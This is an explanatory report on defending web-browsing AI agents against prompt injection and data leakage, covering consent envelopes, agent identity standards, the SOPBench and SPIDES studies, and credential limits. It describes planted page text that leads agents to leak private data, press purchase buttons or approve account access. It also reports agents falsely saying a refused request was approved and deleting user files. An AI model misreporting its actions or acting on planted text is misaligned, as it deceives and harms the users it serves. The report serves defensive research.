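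A vague task causes problems even when the request is read perfectly. If the user asks the agent to complete the pending tasks in a setup guide, she hasn't named an address, so the service refuses the guide's address even when it is genuine. She then has to repeat the request with the address included. Hossen accepts this drawback but didn't measure it, because every address in his test guides belonged to the attacker. Repeating the request seems reasonable for account access, which people grant rarely, but it would be tiresome for everyday clicks.

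The gate protects only the actions that pass through it. If another page of the same service can grant equivalent access without the check, an attacker can send the agent there. Hossen's server also compared the scope with its own record of the request rather than with the user's task. In OAuth the application chooses the scope, so a real envelope would have to list the permissions too. Otherwise, an application meant to read the user's calendar could ask for permission to change it.

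The service should also tell the user directly what it did. In two of the 53 consent runs where the service had refused the attacker's request, the agent reported that the access was approved.

### Telling an agent's request from its user's

A service that requires an envelope from agents has to know when an agent is acting, because users who click for themselves don't file one first. An agent in the user's browser has the user's cookies, device and network address. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, and discusses ways for agents to identify themselves.

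Web Bot Auth is a proposal at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. Under it, an agent's software adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and the website checks it to learn which company's agent is visiting. In 2025, South reported that the web security company Cloudflare and the agent platform Browserbase were among those working on it. The signature identifies the agent's platform, but it doesn't prove who the user is or what she permitted.

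South proposes a form of delegation in which an access token names both the user and the agent. A service that received such a token could distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own clicks and limit only the agent's requests.

Planted text can't remove a signature that ordinary software adds outside the model's control. Agents that never sign their requests are a harder problem. Websites that block bots give developers a reason not to identify their agents, and a service that receives an unsigned request in a valid session will probably treat it as the user's. The service could avoid having to tell the two apart by requiring approval on the user's phone for every new grant, but then the protection would again depend on whether the user reads the prompt.

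A filter in the agent's own browser can make some comparisons without the service's help. For example, it can check a webhook's address against the envelope because the registration request contains the full address. A consent approval is harder to check this way because the details of the pending request may exist only in the service's records.

NIST, which wrote the login guidelines, has begun to work on this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), it asked for advice on how to distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the person who delegated authority to it. It also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict which actions an agent will need, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

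The draft poses these as questions and sets no requirements. It proposes to start with agents inside companies, where the company has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. Individuals' agents are left for possible later work, so someone whose agent reads her personal mail will probably wait longer for guidance than a company will. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST has also started a series of posts on the subject, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

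### Data that an agent carries between sites

A login controls who gets access to an account, but it doesn't stop an agent with that access from copying a bank balance into a public comment. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that limits one website's access to another's data, doesn't stop this either.

The policy restricts only the scripts that pages run. What the agent read on the bank's page stays in its history, so the balance is still in the model's input when the agent types on another site.

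*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a test that measures how often this happens. In the main scenario, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information, for example on a banking or pharmacy page. The user then asks for a harmless task, such as replying to a comment, on a second site where an attacker has planted text. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the private data the attacker wanted. SOPBench combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, mostly using imitation pages.

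ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, was tested more, with 100 runs for each combination. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written planted text, its leak rate ranged from 3 percent for personnel records posted to Reddit to 100 percent for nearly every kind of data entered into a Google Form. Forms normally collect personal details, which may be why the planted request worked so well there.

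Data can also move from one site to another without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page from one site in a page from another and asked BrowserOS to summarize everything in a text box. It copied the private data every time. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained planted text.

Their defense, SOPGuard, applies the browser's rule to the agent:

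1. When the agent reads a page, the software labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier pieces it used, and the summary inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types into a page, the software compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

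SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the benchmark. It made tasks 2.07 to 5.79 percent slower, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 0.8 percentage points on any test, a difference that chance could explain. The five detectors that scanned pages for planted text worked less well. None was reliable at both catching planted text and avoiding false alarms on clean pages. One of the best missed at most 1 percent of pages with planted text but flagged 6 to 44 percent of clean ones, depending on the site.

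Two of SOPGuard's steps are weaker than the browser's original rule. The second relies on a model to identify where text came from, and the violation rate rose slightly when researchers planted text tuned to confuse this step. The fourth asks the user to decide. By definition, a transfer the user approves is not a violation, so the zero violation rate is not evidence that people would answer correctly. A developer could make the software refuse instead of asking, but it would then also refuse legitimate requests, such as sending a friend the shipping address from an online order.

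### Labels on parts of a page

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that the origin is the wrong unit to protect. In one of their attacks, a planted message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't intervene, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In a harmless task, the agent had to compare a product's price on two sites. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, although the agent only needed to carry the product's name from one site to the other.

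The SPIDES system uses information-flow control, which labels data and sets rules for where labeled data may go. Each part of a page has one label for whether the site's operator vouches for the content and another for who may read it. On a shopping page, the product description is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted and public, and the saved card number is trusted and readable only by the user and the shop.

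SPIDES combines these labels with a design that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and acts without seeing untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but can't act. The first model receives the second's results as placeholders that it can pass along but can't read. CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that call software tools, similarly combines two models with information-flow control. Other researchers adapted it in 2026 for agents that operate a computer.

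The separation isn't enough by itself. Zverev and colleagues point out that even a number or a multiple-choice answer from the reading model can steer the acting model if the attacker has supplied false data. In their tests, an earlier defense that lets such answers through stopped every planted instruction, but 43 to 63 percent of the attacks that used false data succeeded.

SPIDES labels the agent's whole working context. If the agent needs to see a review to do its job, it can open the placeholder, but its context then becomes untrusted. If the set of readers *R* may see the context and the agent opens data that the set *R*′ may see, only readers in both sets, *R* ∩ *R*′, may see the resulting context. The labels can only become stricter during a task.

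The software then applies three rules:

- **Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a site the user trusts**, where she may have an account, requires that nothing untrusted has influenced the action.
- **Filling in a form without submitting it, or acting on any other site**, requires either that nothing untrusted has influenced the action or that the site may read all the data involved.
- **Running arbitrary code in the browser** is never possible.

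If an action breaks either of the first two rules, SPIDES asks the user.

In one attack, Choi and colleagues' agent mistook part of a product review for a control and pressed the purchase button. Under these rules, the acting model would see a placeholder instead of the review. If it opened the placeholder, the purchase would need the user's approval. A harmless click on the next review would need approval too, because the software can't know in advance what a click will do.

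The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, they assumed the worst case and replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's once planted instructions reached it. The high attack success rates without a defense therefore don't measure how well these models resist planted text. The table combines the results for all tasks and attacks.

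| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeded, no defense | Attacks succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
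| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |

With SPIDES, the task completion rate fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for the two GPT models and Sonnet. It rose for Opus 5.5, partly because the company's safety filters had blocked some harmless tasks that involved passwords, and SPIDES hid the passwords from the acting model. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

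The zeros assume a user who always recognizes a request that an attacker has influenced. Real people are much less reliable, and SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. To get the same protection without a user to approve requests, a developer would have to make the agent refuse whenever it would otherwise ask, and fewer tasks would succeed.

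The other large assumption is that websites will label their content correctly. The researchers labeled their own test sites, but on the real web each operator would have to add the labels and keep them correct as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But on a site the user trusts, SPIDES treats unlabeled text as trusted and public, so an operator who forgets to label the reviews leaves the agent exposed to any attacks in them. Its lists of readers also name whole websites, so SPIDES can't always tell the right recipient from a stranger on the same site.

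### Smaller permissions, caps and undo

These checks all let through whatever their policies allow, so it helps to allow less. One simple way is to run the agent in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies. If the user has signed in only to a shop in that profile, the agent can't open her mail. With this setup, the agent in Brave's test of Comet would have found no open mailbox from which to take the login code. The protection ends when she gives the agent a task that needs her mail and signs in to it there.

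Narrow credentials do the same for agents that connect to services directly. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an opinion piece from June 2026, gives the example of a token for summarizing a customer's support tickets, which should not let the agent refund her last order. South suggests limiting a credential by number of uses as well as by time. An agent can do a lot of damage in the hour before a token expires, but a limit of three actions would stop it after the third, even if nobody revokes the token.

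Stack Overflow draws its lesson from an attack on Instagram in which attackers took over more than 20,000 accounts. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email address to other people's accounts and send a password reset there. The assistant had the authority to do both. A separate part of the system should have verified that the address belonged to the account, but that check never ran. The attackers spoke to the assistant themselves, so this was not an indirect injection, but the remedy is similar to Hossen's. Ordinary code should compare the account with the signed-in user, so that nothing written in the chat can affect the result.

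Some actions are dangerous enough to rule out, as SPIDES does with arbitrary code. An agent that can never access the user's bank account has no approval prompt there for an attacker to exploit. But whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate every route to the same harm, which is the weakness Hardy saw in a list of forbidden file names. After Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer, Zenity got past the block twice. A list of permitted actions, like the envelope, is safer because it blocks whatever its author didn't think of.

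A spending cap limits the total loss from bad purchases, though some will still happen. If the cap is *C* dollars a week and nobody checks the account for *w* weeks, the loss can't exceed *C* × *w*. With a $200 cap and three weeks between checks, that is $600. The bank or payment service has to enforce the cap, because an agent steered by an attack can't be trusted to. The enforcer also has to keep a running total, as the tests of Google's payment protocol showed.

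Delays and undo give the user more time to notice a problem, but she still has to notice it. If a bank holds every payment to a new payee for a day and sends a message to her phone, she has a day to cancel instead of the few seconds she might spend on a prompt. If she ignores the message, the thief still gets the money when the hold ends.

Undo works well for changes to the user's own data. Automatic backups that the agent couldn't reach would have prevented much of the permanent data loss in publicly reported cases of agents misusing files. Backups don't help with leaks, because even a user who can change a stolen password can't take back a document that a stranger has read. Limits on outgoing data therefore have to apply before the agent sends it.
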